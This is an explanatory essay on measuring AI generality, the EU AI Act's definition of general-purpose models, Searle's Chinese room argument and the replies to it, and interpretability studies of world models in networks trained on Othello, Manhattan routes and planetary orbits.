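Even without such an outside cause, correlated scores don't prove that there is one underlying ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this objection to Spearman more than a century ago. Suppose the mind has 100 small, unrelated skills, and each test draws on a random 50 of them. Any two tests will share about 25 skills, so their scores will correlate at about 25 ÷ 50, or 0.5. With ten such tests, the strongest single factor would account for about 55 per cent of the variation, slightly more than *g* usually does, even though the example includes no general ability.

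A model could still have a general ability, but researchers would need other evidence for it, such as a part of the network that many different tasks rely on.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, conclude that evaluators should measure generality directly and stop looking for a hidden trait behind it. They define generality as a model's expected performance on a task drawn from some collection. They add that the average alone is not enough, since one model might fail only at the hardest tasks and another only at trivial ones, yet both have the same average. Their proposal avoids the dispute about *g*, but somebody still has to choose the tasks in the collection and how often each comes up. Legg and Hutter faced the same difficulty in choosing a reference machine.

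### The case against a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think there is no right way to make that decision. They argue against what they call the linear model, the view that we can rank every intelligent being, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent, with narrow AI below people and superintelligence above them. General intelligence, as they define it, involves a huge number of possible goals and surroundings. Someone could divide these into types, weight each type and calculate a score, such as 3.56. But someone else could choose different types and weights that were about as reasonable and get a very different score.

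Chilson and Schwitzgebel also think that human beings are a poor standard and that every system is narrow in some respects. Our range looks wide partly because we judge it by tasks we care about, in places where we can survive. People can't sense electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and nearly all our plans would fail at once in the deep sea. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that judging a language model by its failures in our surroundings may be as unfair as a dolphin blaming us for our failures in the sea.

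They expect AI to have what they call "strange intelligence", which combines abilities far above ours with errors that hardly any person would make. Nearly everyone who can do advanced mathematics can also remember a conversation from the day before, but GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for memory storage. If such uneven abilities are normal for machines, a silly mistake isn't enough to show that a system lacks general intelligence.

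Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument works well against exact scores, and the recalculations of GPT-5's total support it. But it doesn't rule out saying that one system is more general than another. They grant that chess machines are narrower than people by "almost any plausible metric".

GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten of Hendrycks's abilities and higher in seven, so its weighted total is higher whatever positive weights we choose. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent can beat another in this way across every possible environment, but it can easily happen on a list of ten abilities. Comparing GPT-5 with an ordinary adult depends on the weights, because the adult is much better at storing memories and probably worse at calculus.

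Rough rankings of models are also in regular use. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests into one score per model and gives a margin of error for most. In its figures to June 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro scores 155.1 (range 153.0 to 157.2), and GPT-5.5 Pro, released four months later, scores 161.7 (range 159.0 to 164.9). The ranges don't overlap, so the newer model is fairly clearly ahead on those tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5, which is too close to GPT-5.5 Pro to rank the two with any confidence.

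A single ranking can still mislead someone who needs a model for one job. In late 2025 Google published a comparison of four models on 17 tests, which Fourati reproduces. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did better than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on most of them, including a test of difficult academic questions, where it scored 26.5 per cent to Claude's 13.7. But on a test of understanding what is on a computer screen, which a program needs to do to click through forms, GPT-5.1 scored 3.5 per cent and Claude 36.2.

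### Where European law draws the line

A law that applies only to general AI systems needs a threshold for generality, so that companies know whether it covers them. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of "general-purpose AI models" to meet certain duties, such as documenting how they trained the models. It defines these as models that display "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The definition doesn't require a model to match human performance on any task. GPT-4 fits it easily, even though it scored zero on four of the abilities on Hendrycks's list.

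The Act doesn't specify how wide a "wide range" is. In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines that added a rule of thumb. The model's training must have used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations, and the model must be able to generate language, or to make images or video from text. By a common estimate of six operations per parameter for each training token, a model with a billion parameters would pass 10²³ after about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission singled out language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, so models that generate it can usually do more kinds of tasks than others.

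A developer can use any amount of computation to train a model for a single task, so the guidelines treat the rule only as an indication and give examples of large models that don't qualify. A model that only transcribes speech generates text and may have used more than enough computation, but its range of tasks is too narrow. Models that only play chess or video games, or only simulate the weather, don't count either, however much computation their training took. Conversely, a model below the threshold can still count as general-purpose if it can do a wide enough range of things.

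## The Chinese room argument

The Chinese room argument is only about understanding. A system can do well on a list of human abilities, or count as general-purpose under European law, whether or not it understands anything. Searle first applied the argument to a very narrow program.

### Schank's restaurant program

Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote its restaurant-story program, SAM, in the late 1970s. Searle gives the example of a man who orders a hamburger, finds it burned, and storms out without paying. If you ask people whether the man ate the hamburger, they say no, although the story doesn't mention it. In another story, the man is pleased with his hamburger and leaves a large tip, and people say that he ate it. SAM could give the same answers.

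Schank's program relied on a "script", a stored description of what normally happens in a restaurant. The customer comes in, sits down, orders, eats, pays and leaves. The script also covers some common variations, such as leaving without paying when the food is bad. The program translated each sentence of a story into a formal notation, matched it to a step in the script, and filled in the steps that the story left out. If the customer orders, tips and pays, the story matches the normal sequence, so the program adds that he ate. If he storms out, the story matches the variation in which he doesn't eat. Schank's team wrote the scripts by hand, so they could probably predict most of the program's answers.

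Schank wrote in 1978 that SAM understood stories in the areas it had knowledge of. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he meant that it could represent what took place in each story as a chain of causes. This modest claim may well be true. Searle was attacking the bolder claims of strong AI, and he added in a note that Schank was not necessarily committed to them. By 2015, Schank was saying that no computer can "understand when you tell it something".

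### Inside the room

Searle thinks a good way to test a theory of the mind is to imagine that your own mind works as the theory says. He therefore takes the computer's place:

1. He sits in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, and isn't sure he could tell it from Japanese.
2. He receives a second batch, along with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. The rules identify the symbols only by their shapes.
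3. He receives a third batch, with more English rules that tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back.
4. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the English rules the program, and the symbols he hands back "answers to the questions".
5. After a while, he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers get so good at writing them, that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's.

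The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. Both sets of answers look equally good to them. But he knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, whereas he knows only which Chinese symbols go with which. Searle argues that he has everything a computer has when it runs the program, and that since he doesn't understand the Chinese stories, the computer doesn't either.

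The fifth step goes far beyond anything Schank had built, since nobody would have mistaken SAM for a native speaker for long.

### The premises and who rejects them

In 1984, Searle restated the argument with three premises:

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself does not amount to semantics and is not sufficient for it.

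He concluded that programs by themselves are not sufficient for minds.

Syntax here means the shapes of symbols and the rules for handling them, while semantics is what the symbols mean. The belief that it is raining is about the weather, and someone can express it in English or Chinese, using different symbols. Philosophers call being about something "intentionality". Searle thinks that a computer's symbols have intentionality only in a borrowed sense, because programmers and users give them their meaning.

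The room supports the claim that syntax is not sufficient for semantics, because the man seems to have all the syntax and none of the meaning. Most of Searle's opponents dispute this step. Some accept that the man understands nothing but say that something else in the room might. William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist, rejects the claim itself because he thinks understanding is a kind of syntax, in which symbols for words connect to other symbols that represent concepts.

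Other critics deny that a running program is purely formal, because the computer running it is a physical machine in which some voltages cause others. The philosopher David Chalmers parodies Searle's argument: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. Searle could fairly answer that a cake also needs flour and heat, whereas supporters of strong AI say that it doesn't matter what a computer is made of. But then his three premises don't establish his conclusion on their own, and he also needs the Chinese room to show that running the program adds nothing relevant.

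Hardly anyone denies that people have thoughts with content, though Daniel Dennett comes close. He holds that we attribute beliefs to people, animals and machines because doing so helps us predict what they will do, and that nobody has the special, unborrowed intentionality that Searle describes. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Dennett said he had shown in 1987 that all three premises are false when read in the way the argument requires. People who want to put the computer inside a robot can accept the premises and the conclusion, because they no longer claim that the program is sufficient by itself.

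### Does the whole system understand?

The most common objection to Searle's argument is the "systems reply", which holds that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese but the whole system does. Besides the man, the system includes a rule book, a stock of Chinese symbols and the scratch paper on which he works. He corresponds only to the computer's processor.

The man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, but this doesn't show that the whole system fails to understand it, because a whole often has properties its parts lack. No single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese, for example. Searle nevertheless thought only someone "in the grip of an ideology" could believe that the man and some bits of paper might together understand Chinese.

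Searle answers by supposing that the man memorises the rules and the symbols, does all the work in his head and leaves the room. The entire system is then inside him, and he still doesn't know what the Chinese word for hamburger means. Since the man doesn't understand Chinese, Searle concludes that the system can't either, because it is only a part of him.

This time the inference runs from the whole to a part, and it isn't valid in general either. For example, a man who weighs 80 kilograms has a brain that weighs less than two. Searle needs a special reason why understanding can't belong to part of a person without belonging to the person. The philosopher Jack Copeland suggests, as a possible counterexample, that parts of our brains solve complicated equations when we catch a cricket ball, although most of us couldn't solve them ourselves. Those parts may only behave *as if* they were solving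 equations, but Searle claimed to have proved that no program could be sufficient for understanding, so he has to rule out such cases.

It is also doubtful that the man becomes the system by memorising it. The philosopher David Cole imagines people asking the man in Chinese, "How tall are you?", "What did you have for breakfast?" and "What is your attitude toward Mao?" The answers would come from the program and its data, and they needn't be true of the man. If he also ran a program in Korean, its answers might express different memories and deny any knowledge of Chinese. Cole argues that if there is any understanding here, it belongs to a separate mind that the running program creates, much as one games console can produce two characters with different abilities. Philosophers call this the virtual mind reply. Tim Maudlin wrote in 1989 that Searle had done nothing to rule out two separate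 minds in this situation.

Searle considered a similar idea, that the man contains one subsystem for English and another for Chinese. He replied that the two are not remotely alike, because the English subsystem knows that the stories are about restaurants, whereas the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". But that describes how the symbols look to the man. If there were a Chinese-speaking mind, it would have its own view of them, which the man wouldn't have access to.

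The physicist Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that a person's calculations could produce understanding without affecting that person's own consciousness. The idea is certainly strange. People are unaware of most of what their brains do, as McDermott said of chess masters, but this hidden activity does not seem to create a second person with separate opinions. However, nobody has ever memorised a program that can converse like a native speaker, so we have not seen what would happen.

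Searle's best objection to the systems reply is that it begs the question. The only reason to think that the system understands Chinese is that it gives good answers, and he disputes that good answers are enough. He is right if his opponents claim to know that the system understands. But to block his proof, they need only say that he has not shown that the system lacks understanding.

He also argued that the systems reply would make minds absurdly common, an objection that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* lists as part of his answer. Someone could describe the stomach as processing information, with food as its input, so by the same reasoning the stomach would understand. In the 1990s he went further and claimed that some pattern of moving molecules in a wall matches the structure of WordStar, an early word-processing program. Ned Block, Chalmers and the philosopher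 John Haugeland replied that a matching pattern isn't enough. A machine runs a program only if a different input *would have* led to a different output, as the program specifies. The room would give a different and equally suitable answer if someone asked about the tip instead of the hamburger, but nobody can put a question to a wall. A stomach does react differently to different meals, but not in a way that answers questions about stories, so supporters of the systems reply have no reason to say it understands them.

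### Robots and symbol grounding

Most people know what a hamburger is because they have seen, cooked or eaten one, or have heard one described in terms of other things they know. Researchers at Yale suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols would connect to the things they stand for.

Searle replied that this concedes his main point, that handling symbols is not enough for understanding. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands back move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this. He has more symbols to handle and still doesn't understand any Chinese.

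Anyone who relies on the robot reply has given up strong AI as Searle defined it. That matters much less to whether a machine could understand, since a machine can have a camera. The man's ignorance of Chinese is again evidence mainly about him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which the robot smashes much of Tokyo while Searle sits inside following his notebooks. Nobody would say that Searle had attacked the city, so we shouldn't assume that he is the one who would have to understand Chinese.

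The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that a computer could have beliefs about the world if it had the right causal connections to it. He argued that Searle had shown only that a connection passing through a little man in the robot's head isn't the right kind, but he admitted that nobody knew what the right kind was. According to one family of theories, a state in a robot represents kiwis if the presence of kiwis causes it in the right way. Fred Dretske added that the state must have acquired this role through evolution or learning. On his view, a state that engineers had installed would not really represent kiwis, but a robot that learned about kiwis for itself might really have thoughts about them.

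The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this difficulty the symbol grounding problem. He compared it to trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more symbols. Some words must therefore get their meaning in another way. Harnad proposed that we ground basic words in our ability to recognise things through the senses, and then combine them. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and is told that a zebra is a striped horse, can identify the first zebra she sees.

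Harnad defends Searle against the systems reply, but he thinks Searle's argument works only against pure symbol manipulation. A robot's camera turns light into signals, which nobody can do by following a rule book, so Searle can't take over this part of the robot's job. If he only receives symbols after the camera has processed the light, he isn't doing everything the robot does, so his failure to understand doesn't show that the robot fails too. This is a good answer if much of understanding depends on the senses, but a weaker one if nearly all the important processing happens afterwards, on symbols.

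Harnad also came to think that a robot with well-grounded symbols might still lack the *feeling* of understanding. No test of what the robot can do would show whether it has that feeling.

### Simulating a brain

Another group of opponents proposed a program that copies every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker reading a story. They asked how the speaker could understand the story if the machine doesn't.

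Searle found it odd that supporters of strong AI would suggest simulating the brain, since they had said we could explain the mind without studying the brain. He then imagined the man in the room operating a huge set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The man looks up which valves to open and close, and the Chinese answers come out of the pipes. Searle says neither the man nor the pipes understand anything. The pipes copy the pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to cause mental states, just as a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't leave anyone drenched.

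The pipes are a weaker example than the original room because Searle could report that he didn't understand Chinese in the room, but with the pipes he relies on the intuition that plumbing can't understand things. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland compared such intuitions to those of someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. Waving a magnet does produce such waves, but the motion is far too slow to make them visible. Similarly, a person turning valves might be too slow for us to recognise the result as understanding. The Churchlands agree that the Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese, but they think this is because it uses the wrong kind of computation, applying rules to symbols instead of using a network like the brain's.

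The comparison with a rainstorm also holds only if understanding is like rain. If understanding is more like arithmetic, a good enough simulation of it might be real understanding, since a simulated calculator gives real answers. Searle rejects this example as well, arguing that a calculator doesn't literally add because people give its symbols their meaning.

Gradual replacement is a harder case for Searle. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined surgeons replacing someone's brain cells, one by one, with chips that respond to every input exactly as the old cells did. She would go on speaking as before. If Searle is right that copying the pattern isn't enough, Pylyshyn suggested, her words would eventually become mere noises to her. Yet she would still insist that she understood them, because the chips would make her say whatever the cells would have.

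Searle accepted that something other than neurons might produce a mind. He thought Martians might have minds with a different chemistry, and compared the question to whether anything besides chlorophyll can carry out photosynthesis. He could say, then, that chips might or might not have the right causal powers. But we can test for photosynthesis by looking for its products. Since Searle did not accept behaviour as proof of understanding, it is hard to see how anyone would discover which materials can produce it. This is a serious gap in his account of how minds arise, though it doesn't by itself show that a program is enough.

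### Other people's minds

We know only from what other people say and do that they understand Chinese. Some of Searle's critics concluded that if a computer behaves in the same way, we must say that it understands too. Searle replied that he was asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. He argued that it can't be just computation and the right output, because the room has both without any understanding.

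This answer depends entirely on the room. Searle gives a better answer in his remarks about animals. We naturally attribute intentions to dogs and monkeys, partly because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise, and partly because they have eyes, noses and skin like ours, so we assume their behaviour has similar causes. Maudlin reasoned in a similar way when he compared judging a machine to buying apples in a market full of imitations.

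If the Martians in Block's thought experiment learned Chinese, most people would probably accept that they understood it, however different their biology. Searle could agree that this would be sensible as long as we knew nothing else about them. He said the same about a robot that behaved just like a person, but added that we would change our minds if we found that it ran a program. The critics' best reply is that this discovery should change our minds only if we already know that programs can't produce understanding.

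Another objection concerns evolution. If some creatures could behave exactly as if they understood, without understanding, natural selection could not distinguish them from creatures that did understand, so understanding seems useless. Searle might answer that evolution happened to produce brains that get the right behaviour by understanding, even if other methods were possible. Understanding would then be useful in the same way that wings are useful to birds, even though balloons can fly without them.

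John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil applied the Chinese room argument to chess. In his reply, *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999* (1999), the robotics researcher Hans Moravec described a chasm between the intuitions of traditional philosophy of mind and the newer sciences. Moravec thinks it makes sense to attribute understanding to machines for the same reasons as to people.

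### The chess room

In 1948, Turing wrote about a "paper machine" for chess, a set of instructions in English that a person could follow to produce moves without knowing the game. Roland Puccetti used a similar case to argue against strong AI in a comment published with Searle's 1980 article. Searle gave his own version in a 1999 review of Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in *The New York Review of Books*.

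In Searle's version, a man who doesn't know how to play chess receives symbols that, unknown to him, stand for positions on a board. He looks up what to do in a book and hands back more symbols. If the book is good enough, he wins, and the people outside wrongly call him a good chess player.

Searle drew the same conclusion about Deep Blue. He wrote that its symbols might have stood for baseball plays or dance steps without making any difference to the computer. In his view, Kasparov was studying the position and planning, and no doubt also thinking about earlier matches and what it would mean to lose, while nothing like that happened in the machine.

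Searle distinguished two senses of "intelligence". In one sense, he is more intelligent than his dog because he has mental processes that the dog lacks and can use them to solve problems. A calculator has no intelligence in this sense because it has no mental life. In the other sense, people call a machine intelligent because it gets results that are useful to them. Searle thought Deep Blue was more intelligent than Kasparov only in this second, metaphorical sense. The distinction explains how someone can accept everything about Deep Blue's skill and still deny that it was intelligent. But to apply it, we first need to know that Deep Blue had no mental life, which the chess room is supposed to establish.

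Chess may suit Searle's argument less well than restaurant stories do. The word "hamburger" refers to something outside the story. A bishop is defined by how it moves in the game, so a bottle top can serve as one. Dancers whose steps matched the rules of chess exactly would arguably be playing chess. A chess program's symbols therefore need fewer connections to the outside world. The man in the chess room still doesn't know that he is playing a game or that he should try to win. But the whole system does compare positions and choose the ones that favour its side, which gives the systems reply some support.

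Kurzweil answered in a letter to The New York Review of Books that the man in the room was only the central processor. "I understand English, but none of my neurons do," he wrote, arguing that his understanding lay in vast patterns of connections between them. In 2002 he argued that Searle's reasoning would also show that brains don't understand anything, because a brain works by changing the concentrations of chemicals that mean nothing in themselves.

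In his reply to the letter, Searle said that Kurzweil had missed the point. Searle argued that the man doesn't understand Chinese because he has no way to get from the symbols to their meanings, and that the whole computer has no way either. He thought brains are different because we know they cause conscious mental states through specific biological processes.

Kurzweil's comparison shows that we can't tell whether a whole system understands from the fact that its parts don't. It doesn't show that computers understand, since we have independent reasons for believing that brains do. But Searle's claim that the whole computer can't get from symbols to meanings just repeats the premise that syntax is not sufficient for semantics, and the room was his evidence for that premise.

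Some of Kurzweil's other objections are weaker. He called the argument circular, saying that Searle assumes the man understands nothing because he is "just a computer". Searle answered that his only assumption is the fact that he doesn't know Chinese. Kurzweil also thought it contradictory to say that something could answer convincingly in Chinese without understanding it, because a good questioner would soon expose it. That may be true of any machine people can actually build, but Block's lookup table shows that the idea isn't contradictory. Kurzweil also pointed out that the man would need millions of years to follow the program. Searle replied that the example doesn't require anyone to do it in practice.

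### Does a wider range help?

Searle's argument doesn't depend on how many tasks a program performs, because if one rule book doesn't teach the man any Chinese, adding more won't either. Searle said the argument applied equally to ELIZA, to SHRDLU (a program that took typed commands to move blocks in a simulated world), and to any other program that simulates human mental life.

Searle thought neural networks made no difference to the argument, because an ordinary symbol-manipulating computer can carry out any computation they can. A person could also do the computation by hand. For a language model with 70 billion parameters, each token would take about 140 billion additions and multiplications. At one per second, that is more than 4,400 years per token, and the person would still have no idea what the token meant. If the argument is sound, a general language model understands no more than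 SAM did, and neither would a future program that could do every office job.

Few people think SAM understood its stories. The philosopher Andy Clark believes that brain-like networks can escape Searle's argument, but he agrees with Searle that a computer running Schank's program knows nothing about restaurants. If the argument is unsound, we need another explanation of why SAM didn't understand its stories.

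SAM's narrowness may be part of the explanation. In a restaurant script, the hamburger is something that a customer orders, a waitress brings and the customer eats, so a pizza would fit just as well. If the program has no information about meat, heat or hunger, only the programmers' label makes the symbol stand for hamburgers. If symbols get their meaning from their connections to each other, as in a theory like Rapaport's, SAM's symbol has hardly any meaning. A program with general knowledge would connect the symbol to thousands of others, and very little besides a hamburger would fit all those connections.

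The systems reply is much more plausible for a general program than for SAM. Cole's argument for a separate mind depends on answers that express a whole set of beliefs and memories. SAM only answered a few questions about other people's meals, so its answers gave no sign of a mind with beliefs and memories of its own. A restaurant script probably wouldn't help it say what the man would have done if the waitress had dropped his hamburger on the floor. A native speaker could answer that easily, so the program in Searle's room must be able to answer it too. Searle moves from SAM to this far better program as if the difference didn't matter, but it matters a great deal to his opponents.

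In *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, van Emden and Vellino argue on quantitative grounds that Searle's thought experiment isn't relevant to Turing's full test. They say an equivalent argument does apply to a narrower test, in which the machine only has to play a chess endgame. The AI pioneer Donald Michie used the term "human window" for the region between tablebases and pure calculation, where people can follow what a program is doing. Van Emden and Vellino think the human window offers a hint of what a machine's internal representations would have to be like to match human thought.

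But adding tasks doesn't help by itself. A program with a thousand separate scripts, for hairdressers, airports, weddings and so on, would cover about a thousand times as many situations as a program with only a restaurant script. Yet if the scripts shared nothing, the program would not connect "burned" in the restaurant with "burned" in a house fire, and it would have no better claim to understand the word than the one-script program. The systems reply gains strength only if the program combines what it has stored about heat, money or hunger whenever a story requires it. A wide range is some evidence that a program does this, because writing a separate script for every situation would take an impractical amount of work.

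By the same reasoning, a narrow program could understand a small subject if the subject were fairly self-contained. Deep Blue might be a better candidate for understanding bishops than SAM is for understanding hamburgers, even though neither program could do much else.

Searle would say that connecting meaningless symbols to more meaningless symbols still produces no meaning. This is consistent, but it again relies on the disputed premise. Harnad's dictionary is a harder problem for a general program because it doesn't depend on what a man in a room would understand. However large and well connected the dictionary is, at least some of its words may still need a link to things outside it. A program that has only ever received text is more exposed to this objection than one that also receives pictures and sound, or one that can pick up a hamburger and detect that it is hot.

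## What trained models contain, and whether it is understanding

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, made an argument about language models similar to Harnad's dictionary, in which every definition leads only to more symbols. They argued that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn what the language means. They define form as the marks, sounds or characters, and meaning as the link between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. Someone who says "Open the window!" has a real window in mind, and a listener understands the sentence by working out what the speaker intends.

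### The octopus test

Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns, and it eventually learns to predict B's replies accurately. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself.

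The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that after similar messages. Then a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with actual bears or sticks.

Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI. One of its five answers was to punch the bear and run to the store. GPT-2 also never correctly completed "Three plus five equals", a problem they wrote was beyond "any pure LM", meaning any system trained only to predict text. This forecast proved wrong the year it was published, when OpenAI's GPT-3, which also learned only from text, got every two-digit addition right in the company's tests after seeing a few examples.

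The failed forecast doesn't refute the argument, because the answer to a sum is itself text, and the argument is about how words relate to things outside text, such as a stick. The argument also doesn't cover most current chatbots, because their developers train them on pictures paired with words as well as on text. Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn some meaning from such data.

Bender and Koller's argument suggests that a model trained only on text should contain a record of which expressions go together, but no working model of the situation those expressions describe. They allow that it may learn grammar and which words are similar. But they say that the octopus can only rely on what B said after similarly worded messages, and that to keep impersonating B it would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies.

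### Probes and interventions

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them on. Researchers can record these activations and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from them. To find out whether a network represents the position in a board game, they collect activations from many games, train the probe to identify what is on each square, and test it on games not used in training. They then repeat the process on a network with random settings for comparison, since even that network's activations carry some information about the input.

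A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network's activations, but not that the network uses it. A powerful probe may also itself compute the property from simpler information in the activations.

An intervention is stronger evidence because it tests cause and effect. Researchers change the activations partway through a calculation so that the probe reads a black disc instead of a white one, then let the network finish. If the output changes as a black disc would require, the network was relying on those activations.

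### The Othello experiments

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) applied both methods to a small network trained on Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. They generated 20 million games of random legal moves and trained the network to predict the next move. It received each game as a list of moves, using 60 arbitrary tokens for the 60 squares where players can place a disc, with no description of the board, colours or rules.

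The trained network's top-ranked move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another network on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves. When tested on all four openings, it made illegal moves only 0.02 per cent of the time.

Their probe read the contents of each square from the activations with an error rate of 1.7 per cent, compared with about 26 per cent for the same kind of probe on a network with random settings. For the intervention, they changed one disc in the represented position and compared the network's top moves with the legal moves in the altered position, counting wrong inclusions and omissions as errors. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, whereas its original predictions would have averaged 2.68. The edits worked even for positions that could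 never arise in a legal game, with an average of 0.06 errors.

A simpler probe, which can only add up weighted activations, had error rates above 20 per cent. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that it failed because the network represented discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. When the simple probe classified discs as "mine" or "yours" instead, it was right 99.6 per cent of the time. They could also change a disc in the network's representation by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations, which left only 0.10 errors per position. These results make it less likely that the board representation came from the elaborate probe rather than the network.

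From about the middle of the game, however, the network sometimes determined the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable, and it did so more often towards the end. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it also had shortcuts for nearly full boards. Editing the network's internal board still changed its moves late in the game, so it seems to have used both the board and the shortcuts.

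Later work extended the probing to larger and more varied models. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the board layout.

These results count against the idea that predicting form produces only a record of which tokens go together. But they don't show that the octopus could learn about bears. A programmer who knows the rules of Othello can calculate a position from the list of moves, because the moves completely determine it, but can't calculate a physical object such as a coconut from the word for it.

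### Finding a way through Manhattan

A network can pass the usual tests for an internal model and still fail when circumstances change slightly. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained networks on routes through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Each route gave a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained one network on shortest routes, another on shortest routes from maps with slightly altered distances, and a third on routes that wandered at random.

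All three networks proposed legal turns almost every time, and a probe could usually identify the current intersection from their activations. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97 per cent of the time, even between pairs of places that had not appeared together in its training data.

The researchers then added detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal one that kept the destination within reach. The table shows the share of routes that stayed legal. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the networks' activations in *World Modeling in Transformers*, and the last column shows the share of intersections they could identify correctly at least 90 per cent of the time.

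| Training routes | No detours | Detour at 1% of turns | Detour at 75% of turns | Intersections identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 0% | 12.7% |
| Shortest, altered distances | 96% | 52% | 0% | 17.1% |
| Random wandering | 99% | 99% | 74% | 99.6% |

A driver with a map of the city would hardly notice a detour at one turn in a hundred. Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that each network's routes implied. Even the map from the network trained on random wandering contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. They concluded that none of the networks had recovered the street map.

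Beckmann and colleagues agree about the networks trained on shortest routes, but not about the third network. They found that its activations represented nearly every intersection, and that a probe could identify the next intersection for 89 per cent of legal moves. When they changed the network's represented position to a different intersection next to the destination, it produced the correct turn from there in 93 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent when they used the patterns for random intersections.

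The researchers think the false streets appear because the network has a good map but sometimes loses track of its position. It stores patterns for more than 4,500 intersections in a space with far fewer dimensions, so the patterns overlap. On a long ride far from the destination, a situation that hardly ever occurred in training, the signal for the true position weakens and the pattern for another intersection can take over. The network then outputs a turn that would be legal at that other intersection. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal throughout the ride, the share of rides without illegal moves rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. In a harder test, with frequent detours chosen to be as unhelpful as possible, the success rate rose only from 63 to 72 per cent, so losing track of its position may not be the network's only problem.

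The behavioural tests had therefore detected a real weakness but suggested the wrong cause for it in one of the three networks, because a network can get lost even with an excellent map.

The training data also mattered a great deal. A network that sees only shortest routes can do well without learning about streets those routes rarely use, whereas random routes cover them all. Vafa and colleagues found a similar difference in Othello, where a network trained on random games handled forced changes of move almost perfectly, while one trained on championship games failed at once. The championship network had far fewer games to learn from, so variety may not be the whole explanation. Even so, skill on a narrow set of examples is weak evidence of an accurate internal model.

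### Predicting orbits without the law of gravitation

Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits. Isaac Newton later explained those orbits by a force that also accounts for tides and falling apples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learned to predict orbits would also learn the force that explains them.

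They simulated 10 million solar systems under Newton's laws and trained a network with 109 million adjustable numbers to predict the planets' positions. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best fit its answers.

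Under Newton's law, the gravitational force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The researchers applied the search to five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none close to Newton's. Three of the five did not include distance. When they gave a comparison system the true masses, positions and speeds, the search recovered the correct law every time.

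The comparison is a little unfair, because a light planet's mass hardly affects its path around a heavy sun, so the orbits gave the network little information about that part of Newton's formula. But this can't explain why distance disappeared, since the network received the positions of both the planet and the sun. The experiment is good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't require the deeper law, at least in a small network trained only on orbits. It doesn't show what a language model also trained on physics textbooks would do.

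In the same study, researchers also trained networks to report the whole Othello board. When the networks got it wrong, the board they reported often still had the same legal moves as the real one. The researchers took this as a sign that the networks keep only enough of the board to choose a legal move. But Beckmann and colleagues found both an accurate map and a similar grouping in their Manhattan network, where intersections with the same legal turns had similar patterns. The grouping helped because a network that confuses two such intersections can still make a legal turn. Such grouping is therefore poor evidence by itself that a network lacks a fuller model.

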